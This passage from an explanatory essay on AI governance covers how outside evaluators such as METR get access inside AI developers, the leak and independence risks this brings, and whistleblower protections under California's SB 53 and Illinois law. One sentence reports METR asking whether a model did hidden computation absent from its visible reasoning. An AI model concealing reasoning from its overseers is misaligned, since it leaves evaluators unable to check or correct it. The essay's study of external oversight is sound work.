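- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report on these terms.
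- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact certain information, and the evaluators may challenge the redactions in public.
- At the top level, they have similar publication rights and work almost like employees. Only METR has this access so far. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

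Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An evaluator working nearby can ask about anything nobody wrote down, such as why a test went ahead, while people still remember, and then make her own note. The agreement should settle who keeps such notes, because METR's staff are working on Anthropic's hardware.

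METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The last two exclusions could matter a lot. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model wasn't doing a lot of computation that didn't appear in its visible reasoning. The answer depends partly on the architecture, so METR may again have to accept what the company tells it. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice. Lawyers were involved early in the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, and if the same happened at Anthropic, some of the best explanations of a bad decision could be in documents METR can't open. A company could reduce this problem by having engineers record their reasons in the ordinary incident log before anyone consults a lawyer.

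OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a first step rather than a retreat.

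### Reviewers who leak and reviewers who hold back

Each additional reviewer is another person who could leak the work. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. METR has careful confidentiality rules, but a thief still took one of its access keys, and sensitive transcripts ended up in the wrong database.

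The risk that evaluators add depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose, as before, that each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. If 200 employees have read a Risk Report, adding six evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 86.6% to 87.4%. If eight people know a dangerous training method, adding six evaluators raises it from 7.7% to 13.1%, while adding one raises it only to 8.6%. A company could sensibly let the whole METR team read its decision notes but let only one evaluator open a sealed technical annex, on a machine that never leaves the building. Giving evaluators company laptops and an office makes a leak less likely than sending files to their own systems would.

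Reviewers who need a company's goodwill may go easy on it. In its early 2026 study of four companies' internal models, METR let each company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to maintain its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

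Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is ordinary good editing. Letting a company withdraw without public notice seems worse, because a company with something alarming to hide could have left, and the public would have seen a report on three companies without learning that there had been a fourth. An agreement could allow companies to withdraw but require the reviewer to announce it. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reviewers be open about redactions and the limits of their access.

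Money can compromise a reviewer too. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that several evaluators objected to such overlaps in an open letter, arguing that nobody should assess a laboratory from the inside while doing other substantial business with it. The Illinois law is stricter than these voluntary arrangements. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants its contract renewed has some reason to be lenient.

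There is little evidence yet on how much any of this distorts what reviewers publish. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning several times and kept its access, which is encouraging. But it has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, and nobody knows how the company would react if a reviewer told it to stop using a model.

### Whom an employee may tell

An outside evaluator may never learn which question to ask, but someone on the team often knows. The law protects team members who share this knowledge with certain people.

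Under SB 53, a developer can't forbid or punish such a disclosure by a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so an Anthropic employee who talks to METR's team is relying mainly on her employer's encouragement.

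California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who warns that a medical model is unsound might not qualify. A programmer who writes training code may not be a covered employee, though she can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

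Secrecy about the work doesn't remove these protections. The developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report, and the public can't obtain the report through a records request. A federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Protections are more limited for classified government work. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, and an engineer can commit a crime by giving classified material to an official who isn't cleared to receive it. She should find out which inspector general or other cleared official handles such complaints before she describes the work to anyone else.

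California's SB 53 also requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the complaints and responses every quarter, except for anyone accused in a complaint. SB 53 already contains all of these features, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents similar rules in Illinois as an advance on California's. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

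Anonymity doesn't protect people much in a small compartment. If only eight people know about Project Lantern, a complaint about it must have come from one of them, and the project lead can probably guess which. The complaint channel would work better if an outside director received complaints about secret projects and passed on only what the investigators needed.

An employee doesn't need documents to have this protection, because reasonable cause can come from what she saw or heard. But if the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report was probably one of the reasons. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A dated complaint and the monthly replies to it would help her considerably. If she complained anonymously, she will also need to prove that the complaint was hers, which she could do with the receipt.

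Taking the files home is much riskier. An employee who copies thousands of pages may look like Ding or Li, whatever her motives. She would usually do better to note a document's title, date and location, and let the attorney general demand it. On a team with a verbal-by-default rule, she may have no document to identify, and investigators would have to start by asking her colleagues what they remember.
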